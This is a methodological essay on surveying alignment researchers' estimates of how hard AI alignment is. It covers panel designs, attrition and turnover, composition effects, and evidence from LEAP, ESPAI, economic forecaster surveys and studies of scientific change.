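The surveyor also has to keep a list of everyone invited, with whatever is publicly known about their careers, and publish each group's size, mean and standard deviation, along with the share of its estimates above a few fixed thresholds. In the published figures, the surveyor needs to merge groups of fewer than about ten people. When only five people from one organisation answer, as with MIRI in 2021, a published mean and median come close to revealing each person's answer.

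## Following the same people over time

Kitagawa's formula and cohort tables estimate how far people changed their minds by comparing two different sets of respondents. In a panel, the same people answer twice, so the surveyor can subtract each person's first answer from their second. The mean of those differences is the average within-person change. Newcomers have no first answer, so they can't affect this average.

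In the three-group example, a panel of the original 100 respondents would have shown a rise of 7.5 points, provided each person's estimate changed by as much as their group's average. This is the changed-minds figure calculated with Year 1 shares, and the surveyor can get it without sorting anyone into groups.

This figure is a poor guide to the views of today's community if many members joined later. A panel also removes the effect of people joining but not of people leaving, because the figure covers only those who kept answering.

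A panel also reveals changes that cancel out in an average. If half the members raise their estimates by 20 points and the other half lower theirs by 20, the mean stays the same, and only a panel shows that everyone changed their mind.

### The gain in precision

People differ from one another much more than they differ from their own earlier selves. When a surveyor compares two separate samples, the differences between people add noise to both averages. In a panel, most of that noise cancels out. If the standard deviation of the answers is σ at both dates, n people answer each time, and r is the correlation between a person's two answers, the standard error of the change in the mean is:

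σ × √(2 × (1 − r) / n)

For two separate samples, r is zero. With a standard deviation of 25 points and 200 respondents in each survey, the standard error of the change in the average is 2.5 points. In a panel of the same size with an r of 0.7, it is about 1.4 points. A three-point change would be hard to tell from chance with separate samples and probably real in the panel.

| Correlation between a person's two answers | Standard error of the change, 200 people | Size of each separate sample that would do as well |
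| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.5 points | 200 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 points | 286 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 points | 400 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 points | 667 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 points | 2,000 |

The field has perhaps 600 full-time technical staff, too few to recruit two separate samples of 667, so a panel is the only practical way to get that precision.

Nobody has measured how strongly a person's estimates of alignment difficulty correlate over time, and 0.7 may be too high. The closest evidence comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia since 1990, in which economists predict American growth, inflation and other figures every quarter. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, followed 140 of these forecasters from 1992 to 2006. The correlation between a forecaster's inflation forecasts was 0.69 for forecasts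 made a quarter apart, 0.48 for those a year apart and only 0.11 for those four years apart.

Even those figures are probably too optimistic, because they partly reflect the whole panel moving up or down together. A panel's precision depends on whether people keep their place relative to one another. The correlation between their ranks a year apart, which captures this better, was 0.32. With that correlation, the standard error in the example would be about 2.1 points, modestly smaller than with two separate samples.

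Estimates of alignment difficulty could be steadier than inflation forecasts. Inflation forecasters learn each year whether they were right, and their next forecast is about a different year. People estimating whether alignment will fail get no such yearly result, and the question stays the same. Some traits of the inflation forecasters also lasted much longer than their forecasts did. Their uncertainty, measured by the spread of probabilities they gave, had a correlation of 0.59 a year apart and 0.55 four years apart.

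The gain also depends on how many people come back. A panel that starts with 200 members needs to keep at least 60 of them to match the precision of two fresh samples of 200 if the correlation is 0.7, and at least 136 if it is 0.32.

### The first matched results from LEAP

LEAP is the largest attempt so far to follow experts on AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, call it the first continuous panel survey of such experts. They wanted people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and drew up lists of four kinds:

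| Group | Invited, including later additions | Completed at least one survey | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer scientists, mainly highly cited authors and authors of top-rated conference papers | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economists, mainly those who study AI and technology | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Staff of AI companies | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy researchers | 881 | 96 | 11% |

Other people joined, apparently mostly on the recommendation of invited experts, which brought the number of experts to 339. LEAP also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Company staff were the hardest to recruit, which suggests that any panel that needs the safety teams at AI laboratories could have the same difficulty.

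Each month, panel members answer five or six questions and explain their reasoning. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves. Experts who answer every survey receive $2,000 a year, and panel members can win prizes for accurate forecasts. The number of experts who finished the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% between the second and third.

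In the spring of 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first wave for the first time. Members had estimated how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares people's answers from the summer of 2025 with their answers about nine months later.

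| Group | Mean level, Wave 1 | Mean level, Wave 8 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Both waves were answered by 264 experts and superforecasters. In the second wave, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The mean rose modestly, but there was a good deal of movement in both directions. Some of it is probably noise, since people rarely give exactly the same numbers when they answer a question twice.

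At most 399 experts and superforecasters could have answered Wave 1, so at least two thirds of them were still answering in Wave 8. Suppose a third of the experts had dropped out. For the average change among all the experts to be zero, those who left would have had to lower their ratings by an average of 0.4, twice as much as the others raised theirs. This is possible but seems unlikely.

New members also can't explain the rise, which is the main advantage of the comparison. However, the question was about AI's impact, not the difficulty of alignment, and someone who expects AI to matter as much as agriculture might think alignment is easy. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts predicted that AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be somewhat or very positive. The institute could make a matched comparison closer to alignment by repeating its Wave 9 questions about catastrophe.

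LEAP might already include a useful number of people who work on alignment. Murphy and colleagues recorded which experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the field, and included anyone whose work focused on AI safety in that group. The group made up 28% of the first wave's respondents, compared with 14% of those invited. The category is deliberately broad, so it can't stand in for alignment researchers, but a breakdown of it would be the first of its kind in a panel.

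### Earlier attempts to re-interview AI researchers

Two surveys of AI researchers recontacted earlier respondents before LEAP began. For the 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress*, the team wrote to all 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. Of these, 84 (24%) replied, and the team could match the answers of 49.

In 2016, the combined forecast of those 49 people gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2062. In 2019, they gave the same chance by 2076. The forecasts of the full samples, which consisted mostly of different people, moved only from 2058 to 2060. A reader could conclude that experienced researchers had pushed the date back by 14 years, and that newcomers with earlier forecasts had hidden most of the change.

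The data don't support that conclusion. The sample of 49 people was too small for the 14-year shift to be statistically significant. The two groups also answered different questions in 2019. The 49 got the 2016 wording, about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The new respondents got an easier standard, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The easier standard alone could have produced an earlier date.

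The people who came back also differed somewhat from those who didn't. Only 14% had an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who ignored the second survey. In the new 2019 sample, researchers who had studied in Asia expected human-level machines in about half as many years as those who had studied in North America. Losing more of the Asian-educated researchers may be why the 49 who came back had given a slightly later date in 2016 than that year's respondents as a whole.

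The second attempt could be more relevant to alignment. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the organisers contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and gave them the same questions as before. The 2016 survey included the question on how hard Russell's problem is, so some people must have rated the same alignment problem six years apart. The summary of the 2022 results doesn't compare their answers, and no comparison seems to have been published elsewhere.

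The comparison would cover only about 40 people if about 170 rated Russell's problem in 2016, as many as answered the question on safety research, and a quarter of them replied again. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their two ratings, their mean would have to move by roughly a third of a point on the five-point scale for the change to be statistically significant. Even so, these may be the only existing data in which the same people rated the difficulty of alignment twice.

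In the pooled answers, 31% of respondents in 2022 called Russell's problem harder than other problems in AI and 26% called it much harder. In 2023 the figures were 36% and 21%. The total was 57% in both years, but the share answering "much harder" fell by five points. Some people may have softened their views, or a few of the most worried may have been missing the second time. We can't tell which from fresh samples, so it would help to survey the same people each time.

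### What economists and philosophers have learned

In February 2008, the Philadelphia Fed announced that the outlook for growth looked much weaker than it had three months earlier. The 50 forecasters it surveyed expected the economy to grow at an annual rate of 0.7% that quarter, down from 2.2% in the previous survey. Engelberg and colleagues point out that only 42 of the 48 people who answered the previous survey answered again, and eight others joined them. The fall in the average could have come partly from optimists leaving and pessimists joining, and readers of the announcement had no way to tell.

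Turnover was much larger over a year. About 34 forecasters answered each survey from 1992 to 2006. Engelberg and colleagues compared surveys a year apart and found that 43 or 44 people had answered at least one of the two, but only about 25 had answered both.

Turnover would do little harm if the Fed drew new forecasters at random from a stable population and people missed surveys for reasons unrelated to their views. Engelberg and colleagues found no evidence for either assumption. The Fed recruited new members when the panel became small, and nobody knew why some forecasters didn't reply. In early 2007 the Fed itself reported that new members expected lower inflation than earlier ones, and that this had contributed to a fall in the long-term forecast.

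Engelberg and colleagues recommend following individuals and, if a single trend line is necessary, using a group whose membership doesn't change. They plot each forecaster as an arrow from the old forecast to the new one. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2001, before and after the 11 September attacks, nearly all the arrows pointed towards lower growth, but some forecasters became more certain and others less. An average would have shown the fall in expected growth but hidden the fact that forecasters' certainty moved in different directions.

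A fixed group is hard to keep for long. In 2004 the Fed's staff considered building a panel of people who had answered every survey since 1999, but found that nobody had. Comparing each pair of surveys among people who answered both is more practical, though the group will differ from one pair to the next.

PhilPapers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020 and reports the change in their views in three ways. The first compares 99 departments from 2009 with 100 comparable departments from 2020, chosen largely by rankings. The second compares the same departments in both years, and the third compares the same people. The 2020 survey gave philosophers more ways to endorse a combination of views, so all three comparisons count only those who endorsed a single option.

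The three versions could help with alignment too. Here are invented results for the percentage chance that alignment fails:

| Comparison | First survey | Second survey | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparable organisations | 38 | 30 | −8 |
| Same organisations | 38 | 34 | −4 |
| Same people | 40 | 42 | +2 |

Half of the eight-point fall comes from the surveyor changing which organisations to count. Within the organisations that appear both times, the average fell by four points even though the people who answered twice became slightly more worried, so turnover must account for the difference. The last row starts at 40 instead of 38 because people who answer twice aren't quite typical of those who answer once.

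### How panels go wrong

The most obvious problem is attrition, the loss of members between waves. The surveyor already knows what these people used to think, which isn't true of people who never responded to a first invitation. If their first answers were similar to those of the people who stayed, that is somewhat reassuring. If they were more optimistic, the surveyor can give more weight to the remaining optimists, but this assumes that optimists who left changed their minds as much as optimists who stayed.

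Without such an assumption, attrition leaves a wide range of possible answers. Suppose that 150 of 200 members come back and have become three points more worried on average, and that the 50 missing members previously averaged 40%. Their mean could now be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the true change for all 200 lies between −7.75 and +17.25 points. If the surveyor assumes that the missing members moved by no more than ten points on average, the range narrows to between −0.25 and +4.75 points.

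The best remedy is to lose fewer people. A surveyor can offer a one-question version to members who don't have time for the full survey, and should keep writing to members who have left alignment. Second answers are especially important from people who quit because they think the problem is nearly solved, as Garriga-Alonso did. Dropping them when they change jobs reproduces the exit effect in the panel.

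A second problem is panel conditioning, in which taking part changes people's answers. A member who estimates the chance of failure every few months may read more about alignment, or may repeat an old number to look consistent. LEAP's members also read background material for each question and can see the institute's published results. The superforecasters began 0.36 levels below the experts and ended 0.17 below, perhaps because both groups responded to the same evidence or because the experts' published answers influenced the superforecasters. The public's mean hardly moved, which suggests that answering surveys doesn't by itself push ratings up.

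A surveyor can measure conditioning by adding a refreshment sample, new recruits to the survey who answer the same questions in the same wave. Suppose that, among people who took up alignment in 2022, long-serving panel members give an average estimate of 46% and new recruits give 40%. The six-point gap comes from conditioning, attrition or chance. Attrition is a less likely cause if the members who dropped out had given the same early answers as those who stayed.

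Rotating the panel's members limits these problems. Each member serves for a fixed number of waves, say six, and a sixth of the panel is new each time. Five sixths of the members can then answer two waves in a row, and nobody becomes a professional respondent. However, the surveyor can't follow anyone beyond six waves. A small permanent group of volunteers would make up for some of this.

A closed panel also becomes less representative over time, because its members gain experience and no newcomers join. If the alignment community doubles every three years, the panel covers at most half of it after three years and a quarter after six, even if nobody leaves. Its results will then reflect veterans' opinions accurately but leave out most of the people whose arrival caused the composition effect.

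Refreshment samples solve this problem as well, and they allow an exact account of the change in the community's average. Let S₁ and S₂ be the average estimates of people who were members at both dates, L₁ the earlier average of those who then left, and E₂ the average of those who joined. If λ is the leavers' share of the first group and ε the entrants' share of the second, then:

A₂ − A₁ = (S₂ − S₁) + ε × (E₂ − S₂) − λ × (L₁ − S₁)

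Suppose the community has 200 members, of whom 160 stay and 40 leave. The stayers' average estimate starts at 40% and rises to 43%, while the leavers' average was 30%. Another 160 people join, with an average of 25%. The community's mean falls from 38% to 34%. The stayers' change of mind adds three points, the departure of the more optimistic leavers adds two, and the newcomers subtract nine. Repeated cross-sectional surveys can't separate these three effects because they don't show which earlier respondents later left.

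People with extreme first answers tend to give more moderate second answers even when nothing has happened, because some of the extremity was chance. If the mean is 40% at both dates, the spread is the same, and the correlation between the two answers is 0.7, people who first answered 80% will average 68% the next time. An analyst who sees the most pessimistic members become less pessimistic may therefore also make the mistake of concluding that good news convinced them. Grouping members by something fixed, such as year of entry, instead of by their first answer avoids this error.

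### A design for a difficulty panel

No panel study yet tracks alignment researchers' estimates of difficulty over time. A workable one would need about 300 people answering a short questionnaire twice a year.

The surveyor should build the sampling frame by combining lists of people who have published safety papers at the large conferences, staff of the organisations on the 2025 field list, graduates of research fellowships, and regular contributors to the Alignment Forum. Each list misses people the others include. The surveyor removes duplicates, records which lists each person came from, and invites people who spend a substantial part of their working time on alignment or did so in the past five years. Every wave should include a search for newcomers.

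To include enough people from each period of entry, the panel should recruit about 100 who took up alignment before 2021, 100 who did so between 2021 and 2023, and 100 more recent arrivals. About half of each group should be staff of safety organisations and laboratories, and the other half people who mainly publish from universities. If 80 people return from each group, with a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.5 between each person's two answers, the standard error of the change in a group's average would be about 2.8 points. The panel could then detect a shift of five or six points in any one group.

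The group that joined earliest will be the hardest to fill, because the whole technical field had only an estimated 300 people in 2022. The surveyor would probably have to invite nearly everyone who qualifies. Three groups of equal size don't reflect the community's make-up, so the surveyor needs to weight each group by its share of the community when calculating the published average.

Each wave should open by asking, always in the same words, how likely it is that nobody will have a workable alignment method in time. If the wording proves unclear, the surveyor should give half the members the old version and half a new one for one wave, to measure how much the wording changes the answers and avoid mistaking that effect for a change of mind. The 2019 survey of AI researchers gave new respondents a changed definition and kept the old one for earlier respondents, so the two groups can't be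 properly compared.

Members shouldn't see their previous answer before answering again, because many would simply repeat it. Afterwards, anyone whose answer has moved by more than ten points could see both answers and say whether the change came from new evidence, a new argument or a different reading of the question. Several of Bensinger's respondents said their answers depended heavily on how they read the question, so this check could remove a lot of noise.

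A panel on alignment difficulty can't offer accuracy prizes as LEAP does, because nobody will be able to score the answers for years, if ever. On some questions, LEAP avoids this problem by asking members to predict what the panel will say in 2030. That would be a poor choice here because it would measure what members think of their colleagues' opinions, which Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers misjudge.

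Surveying people every six months is a reasonable compromise. Monthly waves would track events more closely, but they take more of people's time and make it more likely that answering the survey changes later answers. With yearly waves, more members would change jobs or lose touch, and answers would be less correlated between waves. The surveyor should fix the dates in advance, because waves sent after every alarming incident would mostly record alarm. The surveyor should also store the date of each answer. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, added a much stronger model to its chart three days before LEAP's eighth wave closed, so a few late respondents may have known about it when the others didn't.

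**Entry and exit.** New members say when they came to alignment and from where. When a member leaves the field, the surveyor asks for their current estimate and their main reason for leaving: the problem looks solved, it looks hopeless, the money ran out, or something else. Each member keeps one permanent number, even when they change jobs. This avoids a possible problem in the economists' survey, where there is some evidence that forecasters' numbers were reassigned to new people before the Philadelphia Fed took over. Engelberg and colleagues avoided the older data for that reason.

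**Reporting.** Laboratory staff may hesitate to give a number that their employer could trace, so someone independent should hold the list that links names to answers. The surveyor should commit in advance to publishing the following after every wave:

- the weighted mean and median of everyone who answered;
- the mean change among people who answered both this wave and the last, with its standard error and the number of people;
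- the shares of those people who went up, went down or stayed within five points;
- the effects of stayers, newcomers and leavers on the average;
- the share of each entry group that returned, and the earlier answers of those who didn't.

The surveyor should report the second figure beside the first whenever announcing a change. The costs would be modest. Paying 300 people $50 per survey for two 15-minute surveys a year would cost $30,000, though finding newcomers and following up with people who have left would probably cost more than that.

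### Public statements as a stand-in

Until such a panel exists, researchers' dated public statements are the nearest substitute. Many people in the field have published a numerical estimate, and some have published two. Hubinger and Dalrymple, for example, have both lowered theirs. These drops reflect changes of mind, not the arrival of newcomers.

Public accounts of changed minds can't show how far the average researcher has moved, because people choose whether to announce a change. Suppose that among 100 researchers, 20 lower their estimates by 20 points, 20 raise them by 20 and the rest don't change theirs. If half of those who became more optimistic write about it, but only one in ten of those who became more pessimistic do, the public record will contain ten falls and two rises, an average fall of about 13 points, even though the true average change is zero. In a year of alarming incidents,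 the bias could easily be in the other direction. People who haven't changed their minds rarely write about it.

The questions also change over time. Someone who gave a p(doom) on a podcast in 2023 and another in an essay in 2026 may have meant something different by it each time. An analyst could limit these problems by fixing a list of names first, searching for every statement each person has made, comparing only statements about the same outcome, and reporting how many people on the list have fewer than two statements to compare.

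A better quick option would be to send Bensinger's two questions again to the roughly 117 people who received them in 2021. This would exclude newcomers even if nobody kept a record linking names to the 2021 answers, though without that record the survey would be less precise than a true panel. If 44 people replied, as in 2021, and their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the change would be a little over five points. The survey could detect a shift of ten or eleven points in the old community's average, and probably nothing smaller.

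## When a change of membership is itself evidence

A panel that leaves out newcomers gives a truer picture of alignment only if their arrival carries no information about the problem. People who treat the composition effect as an artifact, a by-product of how surveyors build an average, take this for granted. Their argument has four steps:

1. Readers use the average to judge whether alignment is getting easier.
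2. If it is, researchers should see reassuring results and lower their estimates.
3. When the membership changes, nobody changes an estimate.
4. The part of the movement that comes from membership is therefore no sign of progress, and analysts should remove it.

The argument for subtracting the effect of a membership change is strongest when the surveyor causes the change. AI Impacts added four publication venues to its survey in 2023. That decision did not depend on how hard alignment is, so analysts were right to check for its effect and would have been right to subtract it.

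The argument is weaker when the community changes. Even its first step depends on what the reader wants to know. A government that has to decide this year how strictly to regulate AI companies needs the best current estimate of the danger and has little use for a trend. Holding the community's 2021 make-up fixed would give little weight to many of the people who work with the newest systems.

### Whether newcomers judge the problem better

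The second step assumes that researchers revise their estimates when the evidence changes. The physicist Max Planck doubted that scientists do. He thought that a new truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If he was right, progress changes the average estimate partly through new researchers replacing old ones, so an analyst who subtracts the effect of replacement also subtracts some of the effect of progress.

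Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at leading machine-learning venues in the decade before 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet set off the deep-learning boom. Scientists with more past success, or from established teams, moved towards the new methods more slowly. Those who stuck closely to their earlier work published more, but after 2012 their work had less citation impact. Much early alignment theory dates from before large language models, so the people who wrote it may have been slow to adjust in the same way. People who enter from other fields may adjust more easily. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) suggests that scientists who keep moving into unfamiliar areas become less attached to the ideas they trained in.

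Newcomers also need good evidence of their own. *Social Effects in Science* (2009) describes a computer simulation in which newcomers with milder opinions replaced older scientists. The replacement helped a better theory spread only if enough of the simulated scientists saw experimental results directly and trusted them. Otherwise the theory never took over. In alignment, this would favour newcomers who run their own experiments on models over those who get their opinions from colleagues.

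There is also evidence against Planck's principle. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin note in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) that earlier tests found little support for the claim that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices. Bao and colleagues mention that senior geologists adopted plate tectonics faster than their juniors. We now know that deep learning worked, but we don't yet know whether the newcomers or the early theorists are right about alignment.

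Incumbents have often spent longer thinking about the systems the question is about, which don't exist yet. Someone who has spent two years testing current models knows a lot about them, but Hubinger and Leike disagree about how far that knowledge carries over to superhuman models. An analyst who gives more weight to newcomers because they know today's systems, or to incumbents because they know the theory, has therefore already taken a side on how hard alignment is.

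Surveyors could partly avoid this problem by asking both groups to predict something that will be known soon, such as how often the next generation of models will misbehave in automated audits. The results would show who understands current systems. Repeating the exercise over several generations would also show whether the better forecasters stay ahead as models become more capable. The results would still be only indirect evidence about systems that nobody can audit reliably.

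Laboratory staff are a harder case because they see new models first but, like their employers, have a stake in the answer. When companies hire more safety researchers, the average estimate may reflect both better information and more bias. A surveyor could look for the bias by comparing the estimates of current staff with those of people who recently left the same teams, although people who leave may differ in other ways too.

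### Whether newcomers joined because of good news

The third step leaves out people who changed their minds before anyone surveyed them. A researcher may have stayed away from alignment because it looked hopeless, then joined after reading about a promising result. The surveyor, who first surveys this person after they join, records a new member but misses the fall in their estimate of difficulty.

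This kind of entry is a sign of progress, but it doesn't have to lower the average. Imagine a community of 200 people who put the chance of failure at 50%. Another 200 people stay outside it because they put the chance at 95% and think the work is pointless. A good result brings the outsiders down to 60%, and they all join. The community's average rises from 50% to 55%, although the only people who changed their minds became much more optimistic. Across all 400 people, the average fell from 72.5% to 55%.

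Alarming news can lower the community's average estimate of difficulty, as in the earlier case of a test result that frightens people into joining who are still less worried than the existing members. So even when people's decisions to join are evidence about alignment, nobody can infer what that evidence shows from the community's average alone. Doing so requires estimates from people outside the field, collected before some of them join.

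Many people have other reasons to join. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how money and public attention helped the field expand. In 2022, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, which paid for organisations, research and media projects. Companies and governments have since created salaried jobs. If someone takes up alignment because a laboratory is hiring, their joining is evidence about its budget. That budget may reflect progress, since companies like to fund work that produces results, but it may equally reflect fear of regulators or bad publicity.

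The possible causes predict different patterns:

| What draws people in | When entry rises | Where newcomers go | Their estimates before joining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good results | After a result comes out | Mostly into the line of work that produced it | Recently fell from a very high level |
| Money and jobs | After grants or hiring rounds | Wherever the money is | Close to those of colleagues who didn't move |
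| Public alarm | After incidents or heavy news coverage | Into many topics, including policy | Recently rose from a low level |

The existing data fit more than one row of the table. The jump in safety papers between 2023 and 2024 came after ChatGPT and the public letters about AI risk, but also after new jobs and new results. Most of the papers Silva counted are on subjects such as interpretability, where researchers can make measurable progress and companies also hire.

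When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its Future Fund collapsed, and funding fell suddenly for reasons that had nothing to do with alignment. A drop in entry afterwards might have shown how many people came for the money, but OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and the extra attention probably hid any drop.

Nobody seems to have published data on newcomers' motives. A fellowship that asked its applicants for difficulty estimates could also ask what made them apply, what estimate they would have given a year earlier, and what they would do if they were turned down. The last question matters because people who give up a better-paid career for alignment probably have stronger beliefs about it than those for whom it is the best job on offer. Answers about the previous year would be less reliable than estimates recorded at the time, but they would still be useful.

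### Why the early average is no neutral baseline

The case for removing the composition effect also depends on the unstated premise that the earlier average was a sensible baseline. An analyst who holds membership fixed treats the early community as the standard and later arrivals as a disturbance, but the early community was a selected group too.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, follows online forums and ends up building language models at a tech company. The community spread its ideas through forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prizes. At each stage of a path like the student's, people who found the arguments weak had little reason to continue.

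*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes a blog post by the economist Philip Trammell on how such a process affects opinion. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and each person judges the arguments by their real strength plus some random error. Those who aren't convinced drop out, and the rest go on to the next round. After a few rounds, most people who know the deeper arguments believe the claim, whether or not it is true.

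Suppose the case for a claim has five steps and each person has an 80% chance of accepting each one. Of 1,000 people who start, 200 drop out at the first step, 160 at the second, and so on, until about 328 have accepted all five. The others are sceptics, and each of them rejected a step that four out of five people accept and that all the believers accept. Each sceptic therefore seems to the believers to have made an elementary mistake, even though about two thirds of the original group became sceptics.

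Selection can also inflate the average estimate. Suppose people who hear the case for alignment's difficulty come away with estimates that average 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If only those above 45% are worried enough to work on it, about one in six will join, and the community's average will be about 53%. If the field later offers so many jobs that people join regardless of their estimate, the average will drift down towards 30%. Adjusting the average to remove this composition effect would restore the original bias.

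People dispute whether anything like this happened. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the classic arguments for AI risk had received too little scrutiny given the money and career changes they had inspired, though he still supported expanding the field (*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Future of Humanity Institute). Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk lost some of academia's strengths when they built their own intellectual world.

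Selection can also favour good arguments. There are far more arguments that the Earth is round than that it's flat, and bias isn't the reason. In a comment on Noosphere89's post, a LessWrong user called Raemon said that he had read critics' replies over four years and become more worried about AI, partly because the critics didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence, but thought that selection is strong enough to limit how much anyone can learn this way. That caution seems right, because under Trammell's model believers will nearly always find critics' replies unconvincing, whether or not the replies are good.

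A fair test would have randomly chosen people hear the whole case, which Trammell's filter prevents. Field's reading experiment came closest, but each participant read only one short passage. A better version would pay a random sample of machine-learning researchers to study the arguments on both sides for several days, much as Karger and colleagues got economists to spend eight hours on forecasts. Including both sides matters because, according to a commenter on AI Impacts' casual survey of the American public's reactions to arguments for AI risk, adding counterarguments reversed the direction of the effect. Selection would matter little if the researchers' estimates ended up near the early community's, but if they ended up far below, the early average would be a poor baseline.

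### What happens when eminent scientists die

In most fields it is hard to tell whether people come and go because of new evidence or for other reasons. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. A scientist's death, especially a sudden one, doesn't depend on how the research is going, so the changes that follow it can't be a response to a discovery.

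They compared these scientists' 3,076 narrow subfields with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, and everyone else published about 9% more. Both effects grew over the following years. Most of the extra papers came from outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield before, though they weren't necessarily young.

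The number of outsiders' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number of their least-cited papers didn't increase. The outsiders worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, generally without overturning accepted results.

This is good evidence that turnover alone can move a field, and it supports both sides of the dispute. A field can change direction without new evidence about its central questions, as the artifact argument requires. But if citations are a fair measure of quality, the new direction can also be better than the old one, and an analyst who subtracts the effect of turnover then discards that improvement.

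The study also suggests how an early community can shape who joins it. After a scientist died, entry by outsiders rose by about 13% if the scientist's citation record was above average for the sample. If the record was below average, entry rose by only about 4%, which could be chance. Only three of the 452 scientists sat on a government funding panel shortly before they died, and only three edited journals, so they can't have kept many rivals out directly. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge a leading figure. If prominent pessimists had the same effect on alignment, which nobody has tested, optimists would have been scarcer in the early surveys than in the pool of people who could have joined.

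The turnover in these subfields was small for the alignment community. Former collaborators wrote about 11% of the papers, and the changes would reduce their share to roughly 8%. If their opinions differed from everyone else's by 20 points, the average would have moved by about half a point. A field's output can therefore change noticeably while the average answer in a survey of its members barely changes.

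Azoulay and colleagues measured papers and grants, not opinions, and they warn against applying the results to fields with a different structure. They also point out that gatekeeping can help a young field by letting people build on shared assumptions, so an influx of outsiders isn't always an improvement. This caveat is relevant to alignment because the field is still young.

### Whose opinion the average should represent

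Whether to remove a composition effect depends on whose opinion the average is meant to represent. This choice matters a lot in the earlier three-group example, where incumbents and laboratory staff became more worried, while academics didn't change their minds but grew to almost half of the respondents.

| Whose opinion | Question it answers | Figure to use | Result in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
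| Everyone who works on alignment at each date | What does the field think now? | Pooled average | Falls from 48.5% to 37% |
| A community with a constant mix of groups | Has opinion shifted among people of the same kind? | Fixed-weight average | Up 7.5 points with Year 1 shares, up 3.75 with Year 2 shares |
| The people who were there at the start | Did the evidence since then reassure them? | Within-person change | Up 7.5 points if everyone answers again |

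A journalist would be right to write that alignment researchers put the chance of failure at 37%. Writing that they have become less worried would be accurate for the field as a whole but not for the people in it, because no group lowered its estimate. To check that claim, the journalist would need the within-person figure.

A funder deciding whether last year's research worked should also start with the within-person figure, since it covers people who understood the problem before the results came out. This figure misses outsiders whom the results persuaded to join, so ideally the funder would also follow a sample of people outside the field. A fixed-weight average is the fallback when nobody has followed individuals, and it suits comparisons over many years, when few of the original respondents still respond.

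Someone who wants the most accurate estimate of how hard alignment is can't use any of these figures without adjustment. Suppose the incumbents' average and the newcomers' average are each typically off by 14 points, and their errors are unrelated because the groups learned from different sources. An equally weighted average of the two would typically be off by about 10 points. A pooled average in which newcomers are 94% of the people, as they may be among conference authors, would be off by about 13, hardly better than the newcomers' average alone. If most newcomers learned the subject from incumbents, the errors would be similar and the choice of weights would matter much less.
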